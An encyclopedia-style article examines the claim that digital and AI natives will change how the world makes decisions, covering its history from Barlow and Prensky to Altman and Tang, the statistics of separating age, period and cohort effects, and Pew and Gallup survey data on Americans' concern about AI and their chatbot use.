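# Generational attitudes toward AI and the claim that digital natives will reshape global decision-making

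## The claim that digital natives will change how the world makes decisions

A digital native is a person who grew up with computers and the internet and is therefore usually assumed to be more at ease with them. The newer term "AI native" describes a person who grew up with generative AI, software such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that writes text, draws pictures or produces computer code on request. Since the 1990s, writers, consultants, technology executives and a few public officials have predicted that people raised with these technologies will run institutions differently from their parents. The boldest predict that people who have used AI since childhood will change world politics by finding ways to make decisions together across national borders that their elders never managed.

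Most of this prediction is older than generative AI. An internet activist, a business consultant and a designer of educational games had published its parts by 2001, though the three wanted rather different things.

### From natives of cyberspace to AI natives

John Perry Barlow co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In February 1996 the United States passed a telecommunications law that, among other things, threatened heavy fines for indecent language on the internet. Barlow (1996) responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, a manifesto telling the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online. In its only two sentences about children, Barlow wrote that governments are terrified of them because they are "natives in a world where you will always be immigrants", and that legislators therefore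 give bureaucracies a job that parents are too cowardly to do themselves.

Elsewhere in the *Declaration*, Barlow predicted how everyone online would be governed, whatever their age. Order would emerge from "ethics, enlightened self-interest, and the commonweal", with no elected government, and the Golden Rule would be the only law that all the internet's cultures would recognise. Barlow never said that the children he called natives would build this borderless governance.

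Don Tapscott, a Canadian business writer, came closer to claiming that a generation raised with digital technology would change how the world makes decisions. In *Growing Up Digital*, Tapscott (1997) named the children of the baby boomers the Net Generation. They numbered 88 million in the United States and Canada, compared with 85 million boomers, and Tapscott called them "a force for social transformation" that would impose its own culture on everyone else. The book drew on work with 300 young people. In a speech to the Empire Club of Canada in February 1998, Tapscott reported that 85 per cent of the 300 knew more about computers and the internet than both of their parents, and described a "generation lap", in which children were overtaking their parents as runners do on a track. The speech ended with the prediction that these children would become leaders able to solve problems that their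 elders had created or had failed to solve. Later retellings tend to omit Tapscott's condition that adults had to give the children access to the tools. At the time, half the children in the world had never used a telephone.

The phrase "digital native" became popular through two short essays on schooling. In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001) compared students to native speakers of a language and their teachers to immigrants who learn it late and keep an accent. His examples of the accent include printing out an email to read it and phoning someone to ask whether an email arrived. He argued that this mismatch was the biggest single problem in education. In his account, students were used to getting information fast, doing several things at once and jumping between topics, while teachers taught slowly and in sequence. He believed the students would not go backwards, so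 the teachers had to change, preferably by using computer games.

Prensky (2001) gave the reasons in a second essay, *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants, Part II*. Prensky cited research on how experience alters the brains of laboratory rats, musicians and blind people who read Braille, and inferred that digital natives' brains were "almost certainly physiologically different". Prensky granted that nobody had yet looked at digital natives' brains directly, and that time for reflection had probably been lost. Neither essay contains a prediction about voting, government or cooperation between countries, and politics comes up only in a list of subjects that schools might teach in future.

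Tapscott made the full political claim in his second book on the subject, *Grown Up Digital* (2009), where he described people born from 1977 to 1997 as "the first global generation ever". He said eight norms set them apart from their parents: they prize freedom, customise things, scrutinise organisations, insist on integrity, collaborate by nature, and expect fun, speed and innovation. He argued that they were beginning to transform every institution of modern life and to replace "a culture of control with a culture of enablement". He expected the internet's reach to turn their civic activity into a more powerful kind of social activism, and their collaborative habits to help prepare the planet for a fairer and more secure future.

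Tapscott had far more data this time. Beginning in May 2007, his company surveyed 5,935 internet users aged 16 to 29 online in 12 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Russia, after a pilot with 1,750 teenagers and 20-year-olds in North America. It surveyed older people only in the United States and Canada, with about 400 from each of two older generations in each country. In the other ten countries, the survey could not show whether young internet users thought differently from their elders, so it is weak evidence that the whole generation is both global and distinct.

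The vocabulary changed again after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within eight months, Bank of America was calling the cohort after Gen Z the first AI-native generation, according to Daniel's *Gen Z's digital natives will seem old-fashioned next to 'Gen A'* (*Fortune*, 2023). Linda Corrin, who works on education at Deakin University in Australia, responded to the new label in *Digital Native Déjà Vu*, a title that suggests she sees it as a repeat of "digital native".

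### Who the labels cover

A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, whom researchers can follow as they age. Cohort names are conventions, and survey researchers define them by slightly different birth years. Gen Z most often means people born from 1997 to 2012, but some research firms start it in 1995 or 1996 and end it in 2009 or 2010. Generation Alpha begins in the early 2010s, or in 2010 by some definitions, so a person born in 2011 can belong to either generation.

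| Label | Usual birth years | Age reached in 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 58–76 |
| Generation X | 1965–1980 | 42–57 |
| Millennials | 1981–1996 | 26–41 |
| Net Generation (Tapscott's term) | 1977–1997 | 25–45 |
| Generation Z | 1997–2012 | 10–25 |
| Generation Alpha | about 2010–2025 | 12 or younger |
| AI natives, strict definition | about 2017 onwards | 5 or younger |

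"AI native" is looser than any of these. The strictest definition comes from Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, in OODA Loop's *The Rise of the AI-Natives*. Gourley reserves the term for children who entered kindergarten in or after autumn 2023, when the first school year after ChatGPT's release began. The oldest of them were born in about 2017 and 2018. Matt Britton's *Generation Z and Artificial Intelligence*, a marketing essay for business leaders, uses the term much more broadly, counting Gen Z as AI-native because its members grew up with recommendation engines and social media feeds. OpenAI's *A Commencement Address to the ChatGPT Futures Class of 2026* (2026) describes 2026 graduates as the first to have had ChatGPT through four years of college. Most of them were about 18 when it appeared.

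Under the strict definition, the oldest AI natives turned eight or nine in 2026, so nobody can yet observe how they vote, work or govern. Any evidence about young adults and AI concerns people who first encountered it as teenagers or later. Applying that evidence to a generation raised with chatbots from the age of five is reasoning by analogy, much as Prensky reasoned from musicians to players of video games.

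### Three present versions

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the most quoted recent description of the generational gap at an investors' event in May 2025. According to the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* (2025), an audience member asked what large companies get wrong about AI. Altman answered that organisations and people both become stuck in their ways, and that the difference between how a 20-year-old and a 35-year-old use ChatGPT was "unbelievable". He said older people use it in place of Google, people in their twenties and thirties use it as a sort of life adviser, and college students use it "like an operating system". He meant that students connect it to their files, keep complicated prompts ready to paste in, and hardly make a decision about their lives without asking it, since it remembers the people they have told it about.

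Altman called this summary a "gross oversimplification" and gave no figures for it. It would still matter if true, because the students he described use the software to help them decide, not just to look something up beforehand as they might with a search engine. If they still do this when they run companies, councils or ministries, those bodies will make decisions differently. Altman did not go that far, although he did call slow-moving companies "another symptom" of the same divide. He also compared the gap to the early days of the smartphone, which children mastered at once and older people took about three years to learn. That comparison suggests that older people will catch up with AI too.

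Altman had treated this habit as a sign of sophistication in May, but two months later he worried that it showed dependence. He was speaking at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation on 22 July (Federal Reserve transcript, 2025). TechRadar quoted him describing young people who say they tell ChatGPT everything and will do whatever it says. In a longer account of his remarks, News From The States reported him saying that even if ChatGPT's advice were better than any therapist's, a society that collectively lived as AI told it to would feel "bad and dangerous". He said OpenAI was studying the problem.

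Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes the fullest case that digital natives will change politics. In a December 2025 interview, available in full on the transcript archive SayIt, a journalist asked about Generation Alpha, dating it from 2010 to 2025. Tang called its members "digital inhabitants coexisting with AI" and compared them to gardeners, because they use digital tools to build shared realities while others merely inhabit virtual ones. Tang's argument centres on trust. Older people grew up with vertical trust, believing ministers, professors and leading journalists because of their positions. Generation Alpha, according to Tang, relies on horizontal trust, which people earn by working together. Tang says its members don't wait for instructions from above, treat AI as an aid to human thinking rather than a substitute, and already form communities across borders to deal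 with global problems. Tang gives the example of children in India who work with others in Sweden or Switzerland on Discord, a group-chat platform, and in the games Roblox and Minecraft.

Tang offered no survey or study for any of this, and spoke of having "no question" about the cohort's grasp of collaboration across differences. But Tang also warned that these children face "a crisis of fragmentation" if they inherit only platforms built for addiction and outrage, which Tang calls antisocial media. Tang thinks political division depends on the design of the spaces where people talk, and pointed to online consultations in Taiwan and California where participants of different politics found common ground. On this account, much of the change would come from the tools, and well-designed tools might help people of any age.

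The most ambitious prediction about world order does not mention AI. Allan Patience, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, wrote *Is Gen-Z the transformative generation?* (2025) for the Australian public-affairs site Pearls and Irritations after young people had protested against their governments in Nepal, Madagascar and Indonesia. Patience regards state sovereignty, the principle that each government is supreme on its own territory, as a fiction that protects local elites and leads to war. He predicts that as the boomers die off, Gen Z leaders will have the chance to replace it with a world "based on cosmopolitanism and co-operation". They would do this through what he calls globalisation from below, in which individuals and organisations work together directly, bypassing states.

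In 1964 the philosopher Herbert Marcuse cast students as the new revolutionary class, but the students, Patience among them, went on to well-paid jobs and conventional lives. Patience writes that Gen Z will "possibly not" go the same way, because its members are better educated, make up a larger share of voters than the radical boomers did, and use social media to stay in regular contact with like-minded people abroad. The essay presents the new world order as a challenge facing the "thoughtful" members of Gen Z but does not predict that they will meet it.

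### A modest claim and a strong one

The claim that digital or AI natives will change how decisions get made may mean two things. The modest version is that young people will change how institutions use AI. Recruits who already work with chatbots will bring them into offices, schools and ministries, press for different rules about them, and in time write those rules. Britton's essay, for example, advises companies to put young employees on their AI ethics councils and to treat skill with AI as a basic job requirement.

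The strong claim is that young people will create new ways for people in many countries to reach a common decision and act on it. A fisheries ministry whose junior staff draft their memos with ChatGPT would confirm the modest claim. Confirming the strong claim would take something like a dozen countries agreeing on fishing quotas through a procedure that AI made workable, and then keeping to them.

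It is easy to slide from the modest claim to the strong one. Tapscott does it within a few pages, starting with young employees who dislike hierarchy and ending with a more secure and prosperous planet. In its commencement address, OpenAI praises graduates for rerouting food waste and helping classmates find scholarships, then asks what it would take to build "a movement of high-agency young people". Evidence for the modest claim is much easier to find, but it gives very little support to the strong one, because most of what makes international agreement hard has nothing to do with how well people use software.

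### Who gains from the claim

Several people who made the claim also sold products or services that it helped to promote. Prensky was founder and chief executive of Games2train, a company that made learning games, and the first essay uses one of its products as an example of how to teach digital natives. When *Growing Up Digital* came out, Tapscott chaired what Publishers Weekly called "a corporately funded think tank". Large organisations, including Accenture, Cisco, FedEx, Nokia, Sony and the US Department of Defense, paid $4 million for the research behind *Grown Up Digital* and owned the detailed reports. At least one sponsor's representative, Kal Patel of the retailer Best Buy, also provided an endorsement printed in the book's opening pages, and a sample that Tapscott's company circulated ends with an offer of executive briefings.

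Several people who promote the AI version of the claim have a commercial interest in it. Altman made the operating-system remark in a conversation where he also said that OpenAI wanted to become people's "core AI subscription". His host was Sequoia, a venture-capital firm that has backed OpenAI since 2021. OpenAI's valuation rose from $14 billion that year to $852 billion by May 2026, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT* (Lake, 2026). Britton runs a consumer-research company and has given more than 500 paid talks on the subject. Gourley's firm advises company boards on technology.

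Commercial interest in the claim doesn't make it false, and Altman's July warning ran against his company's interest. Barlow, Tang and Patience had no product to sell, though Tang has spent a decade promoting the kind of public platform the interview recommends. Commercial interest helps explain why the claim returns with each new technology, and why it so often comes with anecdotes and with data that outsiders cannot inspect.

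### The argument in six premises

Altman, Tang and Patience each make part of the strong claim, but none of them states all of it. The most defensible version of the combined claim is as follows.

1. People who grow up with AI differ from their elders in lasting ways. The difference has to be a cohort effect, one that stays with people as they age. An age effect, which comes from being young and fades later, would not do. Nor would a period effect, a change that events bring to all ages at about the same time.

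2. They use AI more, and more skilfully. These are separate matters. A person may open a chatbot twenty times a day and be poor at judging its answers, so the premise requires AI fluency, a measured ability to use AI well, as well as frequent use.

3. They trust AI enough to use it in collective decisions. Asking a chatbot whether to change jobs is a private act. Letting software summarise a public debate, or propose the terms of a settlement that binds other people, takes a different sort of confidence. Trust also differs from reliance, which means acting on what an AI system says whether or not one trusts it.

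4. They coordinate in new ways, across borders. Tang's children on Roblox belong here, and so do the protesters in Nepal who used Discord in September 2025 to choose their candidate for interim prime minister. The premise needs coordination that is new in kind and that reaches beyond one country.

5. They agree enough with one another, and trust shared institutions enough, for this to last. A cohort that splits into hostile camps cannot act as one, however good its tools. And an agreement across borders needs some body to record it, carry it out and settle disputes about it, which people will accept only if they expect that body to act competently and fairly.

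6. They will hold power in time for it to matter. Generational replacement, in which older cohorts die and younger ones take their place, is slow. Gourley expects AI natives to start spreading through business and government only around 2039, by which time others may have settled how the world governs AI and much else.

The modest claim depends on little more than the second of these, since a ministry that hires skilled young people benefits from their skill even if older people catch up in ten years. The strong claim depends on all six. Without a lasting difference between generations, everybody adopts the technology and the young just do so a little sooner. If people don't trust AI with collective decisions, they will use it only for private advice. Without shared institutions, a movement can hold mass protests in several capitals in one month but create no lasting means of governing.

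The premises also affect one another. Greater skill might raise people's trust in AI, or might lower it by teaching them where it fails. Tang counts it as a strength that Generation Alpha no longer defers to ministers and professors, but the same attitude could make it harder to sustain the institutions that lasting cooperation requires. The conclusion could also come true for reasons other than those the argument gives. Diplomats in their sixties might adopt AI-assisted negotiation because it works, and the young would then have had little to do with the new form of coordination.

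## How to tell a generational difference from an age difference

The first of the six premises is that people who grow up with AI will differ from their elders for life. A survey in which 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds answer differently does not establish that, because the 20-year-olds may answer as their elders do now by the time they are 60. For nearly a century, sociologists have had a good account of why generations might differ for life. Measuring whether they do is much harder, for a simple algebraic reason.

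### How youth might leave a lasting mark

In *The Problem of Generations*, the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928) compared belonging to a generation with belonging to a class. Factory workers hold a certain place in the economy whether or not they think of themselves as workers. Similarly, people born at about the same time in the same society share a "location" in history because they meet the same events at the same stage of life. Sharing a location only makes it possible for them to think alike. They become an actual generation when an upheaval draws them into common experiences. Mannheim's example was young German peasants around 1800. They had the same location as young people in the towns, but took no part in the new ideas unsettling people there until the wars against Napoleon stirred up every class.

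An actual generation can contain opposing camps. Some young Germans of that period became romantic conservatives and others liberal rationalists. Mannheim called these camps "generation units" and counted them as parts of one generation because they were responding to the same events and partly to each other. He rejected the assumption that young people are progressive by nature, noting that the old liberals of his day tended to be more progressive than the German student associations.

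Mannheim also thought geography limited generations. Young people in Germany and China in 1800 did not belong to the same generation, because they took part in different histories. By that standard, Tapscott's "first global generation" would need to share more than software. Generative AI might provide a shared upheaval if it changed schools and jobs in many countries at once, but researchers would have to show that country by country.

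Mannheim expected the effects of youth to last because he thought experience builds up in layers. A child's first impressions form a natural view of the world, and people interpret later experiences through it, even if they spend their lives rebelling against it. He thought people begin to question things for themselves at about 17. He cited a linguist's finding that spoken dialect stops changing after 25 as a rough sign of when the deeper layer becomes fixed. On this account, someone who first encountered chatbots at six would take them for granted, while someone who encountered them at 40 would fit them into settled habits. Prensky's description of "digital immigrants" who keep an accent is a popular version of the same idea.

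In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985, first published in 1965), the demographer Norman Ryder explained how such differences could change a whole society. Every year a new cohort arrives and older people die, a process Ryder called demographic metabolism, so a society's views can change enormously even if no individual changes their mind. The newcomers may threaten stability, but they also give society a chance to transform itself, and Ryder gave young adults a prominent part in technological change. He preferred the word "cohort" because "generation" has too many meanings, and he wanted to keep "generation" for parents and children.

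Neither theory implies that AI will produce a distinct generation. Mannheim thought that many age groups never develop an outlook of their own. Faster social change makes a distinct outlook more likely, he argued, but only up to a point. If change comes too fast, age groups follow each other so closely that none has time to form its own outlook, and each attaches itself to an older or younger group. That could happen with AI, since a child who started school in 2023 met much weaker software than a child who started in 2026. Mannheim also observed that older people in a fast-changing society learn from the young and can become more adaptable than the middle-aged.

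### Three effects but only two dates

The first premise needs a cohort effect, which researchers have to distinguish from age and period effects. The weakening of muscles over a lifetime is an age effect. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, gives the Watergate scandal as an example of a period effect because it lowered trust in government among Americans of all ages. The National Academies report *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020) illustrates a cohort effect with African Americans who were adolescents in the 1950s and 1960s, whose early experiences could have set them apart permanently.

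Suppose 20-year-olds worry less about AI than 60-year-olds. This would be an age effect if young people worry less about most things and will worry more as they get older. It would be a cohort effect if growing up with software made them less worried and they will stay that way. A single survey would produce the same figures in either case, because everyone in it who is the same age was also born at about the same time.

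Asking again in later years helps less than one might expect. Let A be a person's age, P the date of the survey and C the person's date of birth. If each has a steady effect, the average answer y, leaving out a constant, is

y = aA + bP + cC

where a is the effect of each extra year of age, b the effect of each calendar year that passes, and c the effect of being born a year later. But a person's date of birth is always the survey date minus their age, so C = P − A. Now pick any number k, add it to a and c, and subtract it from b:

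(a + k)A + (b − k)P + (c + k)C = aA + bP + cC + k(A − P + C)

The last bracket is always zero, so the new effects fit every answer exactly as well as the old ones. Since k can be any number, infinitely many combinations of the three effects fit equally well, and interviewing more people doesn't narrow them down. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) explains that this is why sociologists have written hundreds of articles on the subject and still disagree about how to do the analysis.

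Some invented figures make the problem concrete. Two surveys, ten years apart, ask whether people are worried about a new technology.

| Age | Worried in first survey | Worried in second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 40% |
| 30 | 35% | 45% |
| 40 | 40% | 50% |

Within each survey, people ten years older are 5 points more worried. Between the surveys, every age group rises by 10 points. At least three explanations fit all six figures:

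| Explanation | Effect of ageing ten years | Effect of ten years of events | Effect of being born ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and events | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Events and birth | 0 | +15 | −5 |
| Ageing and birth | +15 | 0 | +10 |

People aged 30 in the second survey were born in the same year as the 20-year-olds in the first, 30% of whom were worried. For being ten years older, the three explanations add 5, 0 and 15 percentage points respectively, and for answering ten years later they add 10, 15 and 0, so all three give 45%. But the first premise depends on the effect of being born later, and the explanations differ on that. Being born later has no effect on worry in the first, reduces it in the second and increases it in the third.

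If all the trends continued, the three explanations would also give the same forecast for a third survey ten years later, with 50% of 20-year-olds worried. If events stopped pushing opinion after the second survey, however, the forecast would be 40% under the first explanation, 35% under the second and 50% under the third. Predictions about what a new generation will do therefore depend on which explanation is chosen, and the data cannot be used to determine which is correct.

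### What better data and added assumptions can recover

Each of the usual research designs measures a combination of two effects. A single survey gives the age effect minus the cohort effect, which is 5 in the invented example. Surveying people of the same age at different dates gives the period effect plus the cohort effect, or 10. A panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, gives the age effect plus the period effect, or 15. Fosse and Winship warn that panels are not immune to the problem. Combining all three designs doesn't solve it, because the panel figure is just the sum of the other two.

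This ambiguity applies only to steady trends. Researchers can still detect sudden jumps and changes in a trend's slope, even when they can't determine the slope itself. If children who started school in autumn 2023 were quite different from those who started two years earlier, and the difference persisted as they aged, researchers could detect the break. A gradual change from one birth year to the next would be much harder to attribute to generation. The strict definition of an AI native, which has a precise starting date, is therefore easier to test than a vague one.

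To go further, researchers have to make an assumption. In the invented example, the cohort effect always equals the age effect minus 5, so people born later are calmer if ten years of ageing adds less than 5 points of worry, and more worried if it adds more. Evidence about ageing from another source could settle which is true, or at least narrow the range of possible effects. In a separate article, Fosse and Winship applied this approach, called bounding, to prostate cancer and homicide rates, and argued that fairly weak assumptions can give limits almost as informative as an exact estimate.

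Researchers need to state such assumptions openly, because one that looks harmless can decide the result. In work on tuberculosis, for example, researchers assumed that age had the same effect on the disease at ages 5 to 9 as at 10 to 14. That assumption fixes the slopes of age, period and cohort for everybody in the data. Another popular method, the hierarchical or multilevel model, treats periods and cohorts as random variations around an average. Fosse and Winship found that it usually sets the steady cohort trend at or near zero, whatever the subject.

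Researchers can also measure the supposed cause directly. Birth year is a proxy for what people born that year experienced, such as more schooling or a bad job market. If using chatbots in childhood is supposed to produce a new outlook, comparing children of the same age who did and did not use them would be more informative than comparing Gen Z with boomers, although families that give young children chatbots may differ in other ways too.

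### Americans' concern about AI from 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage of each age band that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between oldest and youngest |
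|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

The latest figures come from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults whom Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses and surveys online. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), 3,488 of the 4,069 members sampled answered between 22 and 28 June 2026, a response rate of 86%. The rate is 3% when people who refused to join the panel or later left it are counted, so the results depend heavily on weighting the sample to match the population. The margin of error is 1.8 points for the whole sample but larger for each age band. For a band of 500 people it would be nearly 5 points, so the 4-point gap in 2026 may be only sampling error. The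 24-point rise among the under-30s is far too large for sampling error to explain.

In these figures, the youngest adults were 20 points less concerned about AI than the oldest in 2024, and the gap had grown every year. That seemed to support the belief that digital natives are permanently more relaxed about AI. By 2026 the gap had almost vanished, and people under 30 were 8 points more concerned than those aged 50 to 64. Excitement also fell, from 25% to 11% among the under-30s and from 11% to 4% among people aged 65 and over, so the young were still slightly more excited than the old.

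Each row tracks an age band, and the people in that band change over time. Someone aged 27 in 2021 was 32 in 2026 and had moved to the next band. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were 13 to 17 in 2021, too young for the survey, and they account for five of the twelve single years of age in the youngest band. In principle, these new arrivals could have caused some of the rise even if everyone else kept the same opinion.

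People entering and leaving the youngest age band cannot explain all of its rise in concern about AI. Pew asked the same question in December 2022 and from 31 July to 6 August 2023, and concern in that band rose by 13 points. In less than eight months, at most one of the band's twelve birth years could have been replaced. Even if nobody who left had been concerned and everybody who entered was, the figure would have risen by only about 8 points. Setting sampling error aside, the rest must have come from people who changed their minds. Concern among all adults rose by 14 points in the same months, far too quickly for births and deaths to explain. The December 2022 survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the most obvious explanation is a period effect from generative AI itself, though the figures alone cannot confirm the cause.

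The young adults of 2021 can also be followed approximately. They were 23 to 34 in 2026, so they fell into two age bands, one where 55% were concerned and one where 51% were. Unless people in their early thirties are very unlike the rest of their band, this cohort's concern rose by about 20 points in five years. Turning 30 seems unlikely to cause that by itself. Any outlook these people formed in youth did not fix their feelings about AI.

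Events did not affect everyone equally. Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 11 to 18 points in every age group. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose another 13 points among the under-30s and 3 points among people aged 30 to 49, but fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64 and by 2 among the oldest. A simple period effect would have moved all the groups together. Something after 2023, perhaps worry about jobs, raised concern more among the young. Most statistical models of age, period and cohort leave out such interactions between age and period, and adding them makes the effects even harder to separate.

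This pattern fits Mannheim's expectation that an event marks people most deeply when they meet it early in life. A lasting generational difference might therefore be forming, but this generation would be unusually wary of AI, while most versions of the claim need one at ease with it. To test whether the difference lasts, Pew would have to see if people in their early twenties in 2026 are still more worried than others at 35 or 40. AI natives in Gourley's strict sense will not be old enough for a survey of adults until about 2035.

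### The dispute over generation labels

Much of the research on generations doesn't try to separate generational differences from age differences. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed a committee to review this research after an army research institute asked whether employers should manage generations differently. The committee collected hundreds of articles and found that the vast majority each relied on a single survey of people who were convenient to question. The few studies with better designs found little evidence of generational differences in what people want from work, but they did find pronounced period effects. The committee added in a footnote that nobody had produced evidence that a new technology changes one cohort more than society as a whole.

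That footnote contradicts the digital-native claim, but it is weaker evidence than it may look. It reports an absence of evidence in a field whose research the committee had just described as badly designed, and it predates generative AI. The better studies used multilevel models, and if these were the standard kind that Fosse and Winship examined, the method itself would have pushed the cohort trend towards zero. The committee's case against the existing research is strong, but it doesn't prove that cohorts are alike. Even its press release, the National Academies' *Categorizing Workers’ Needs by Generation Such as Baby Boomers or Millennials* (2020), says that the concept of generations can be useful in some instances.

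In *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, the sociologist Philip Cohen urged Pew to stop using names like "Millennial" and "Gen Z", which it had done much to make seem official. He argued that the categories have no scientific basis, except for the baby boom, which was a real surge in births. Pew's five generations lasted 18, 19, 16, 16 and 16 years, getting shorter even as parents were having children later. Naming generations also encourages people to give each one a character and then argue about whether its members fit it. Cohen wanted researchers to use single birth years, decades or other equal spans unless evidence on a particular topic pointed to better dividing lines. More than 330 sociologists and demographers agreed with him, according to *Are Generational Labels Meaningless?* (Cox, 2023).

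Pew, which had earlier called generational analysis "an important tool", announced in May 2023, after a year-long review, that it would compare generations only when it had data on each of them at a similar stage of life. This usually requires decades of records. The rule excludes most of Pew's older polls, because it conducted them by telephone and people answer many questions differently online. Pew also promised to allow for other differences between young and old, such as race and ethnicity, and to use generational labels sparingly. The new rule removes the effect of age but leaves period and cohort effects mixed together, as the second research design above does. A difference between the young adults of 1995 and those of 2025 may therefore reflect a change that people of all ages went through.

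Daniel Cox, who directs surveys of American life, defended the labels. He argued that without a common benchmark, researchers will draw different boundaries and their results will be harder to compare. He considers decades no less arbitrary. He quoted the psychologist Jean Twenge, who calls the names and cut-off dates "merely convenient shorthand" but insists that growing up in different eras has profound effects. Cohen and Cox also disagree about whether people know the labels, though familiarity would not show that the boundaries are in the right place. Cohen's letter refers to Pew research in which most Americans could not identify their own generation, while Cox cites a 2023 survey in which more than 60 per cent could.

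Cox also predicted that technologies including AI would deepen divisions between people born before them and people who have never lived without them. Since the year he wrote, the gap in concern about AI between the oldest and youngest American adults has instead shrunk from 19 points to 4. His prediction may be more accurate for habits or skills, and the people it mainly concerns are still children.

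Bobby Duffy, a social researcher who has written a book on generational myths, takes a position between the two camps. In The Conversation's *Boomers vs millennials free yourself from the phoney generation wars*, he argues that the call for Pew to stop "misses the point" because the problem is how people apply the idea of generations. He rejects the popular belief that young workers are lazy or disloyal, and says that people tend to grow out of wanting to be rich. But he considers some differences real and lasting. Millennials are about half as likely to own a home as people born a couple of decades earlier, and successive cohorts have smoked less and drunk less often. In *Hey Boomer, You and Snowflakes Have a Lot in Common*, an extract from his book, Duffy (2021) calls the replacement of older cohorts a key driver of cultural change. He warns, however, that it gives a false sense of certainty,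 because shocks can change a cohort's course and ageing can return it to "well-worn paths".

Duffy's examples of smoking and home ownership suggest where to look for cohort effects from AI. People usually take up smoking young or not at all, and anyone who starts out behind finds it hard to buy a house. These patterns can last for reasons that don't apply to feelings about technology. Skills and routines learned in childhood might last in a similar way, even if opinions about AI continue to change with the news.

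"Gen Z" is a poor category for this purpose because, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, its members ranged from 10-year-olds in primary school to 25-year-olds at work, with Mannheim's age of 17 almost exactly in the middle. Pew suggests that researchers could instead group people by how old they were when an important technology appeared.

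## How much younger people use AI, and for what

The second premise of the strong claim is that people who grow up with AI use it more, and more skilfully, than their elders. How much they use it is much easier to measure than how well. In the United States, people under 30 use AI far more than people over 50, but since 2024 people in their thirties and forties have come to use it about as much as those under 30.

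The best evidence comes from a survey that Pew ran from 17 to 23 February 2026, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew invited 5,854 members of the American Trends Panel, the same standing group it uses to track concern about AI, and 5,119 (87%) responded, 189 by telephone and the rest online. Only 723 respondents were under 30, so the margin of error for that group is 4.3 points, compared with 2.6 to 3 points for each older group.

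### People in their thirties and forties have caught up

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) gives the percentage of each age group that uses chatbots.

| Age | Chatbot users, August 2024 | Chatbot users, February 2026 | Daily users, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | 31 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | 34 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | 19 |
| 65 and over | 12 | 23 | 7 |

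In 2024, under-30s led people aged 30 to 49 in AI use by 14 points. By 2026 the lead was 5 points, about as much as sampling error alone could produce. People aged 30 to 49 were slightly more likely to use a chatbot every day. Among chatbot users, about 56% of those aged 30 to 49 used one daily, compared with 47% of under-30s. Use rose by 11 points in both the youngest and oldest groups, so the gap between them did not shrink.

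Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024, it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and counted people who hadn't heard of them as non-users. In 2026, it asked everyone whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave it up would have answered yes to the old question but should answer no to the new one, so the true rise may be larger than the table suggests. The change would also exaggerate how far older groups have caught up if young people were more likely to have tried a chatbot and dropped it. But the daily figures, which all come from the 2026 survey, also show the two younger groups roughly equal.

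Few of the new users aged 30 to 49 could have started using chatbots in their twenties. In eighteen months, people from fewer than two new birth years enter that twenty-year age group, which could explain only about 2 points of the 20-point rise. Most of the other new users must have taken up chatbots in their thirties and forties. This period effect fits Altman's comparison with smartphones, which he said older people took about three years to learn. ChatGPT had been available for a little over three years when Pew did the survey.

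People over 50 may not take up chatbots as younger people have. About two-thirds of American adults who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Asked why, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason and 29% cited not knowing how. If older people stayed away mainly because technology was a foreign language to them, as Prensky's image of the digital immigrant implies, we would expect more people to cite not knowing how. Many older people also encounter AI without opening a chatbot. Among people aged 50 to 64, 59% read the AI summaries that appear above search results, compared with 72% of people under 30.

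### Use among the young has levelled off

According to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), 22% of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily and another 29% weekly, while 19% never used it. These figures had hardly changed since 2025. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people in this age group from 24 February to 4 March 2026, with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures. Gallup draws its panel at random from the population, and it reached 695 of the younger respondents through parents on the panel. The margin of error was 3.6 points.

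Pew similarly found that the share of Americans using ChatGPT rose between early 2025 and early 2026 in every age group except the under-30s. Young people took up chatbots first, and their use levelled off while older people were still starting. If that continues, young people's lead will keep shrinking for a while, even if none of them stop using chatbots.

The two surveys found different levels of AI use, even though they took place within weeks of each other. Gallup found fewer daily users than Pew (22% against 31%) but also fewer people who never used AI (19% against 34%). The surveys covered different age ranges and asked different questions. Gallup asked how often people use AI in their "daily life", which some respondents may have taken to exclude work, while Pew asked specifically about chatbots. Comparisons within one survey are therefore safer than comparisons between the two.

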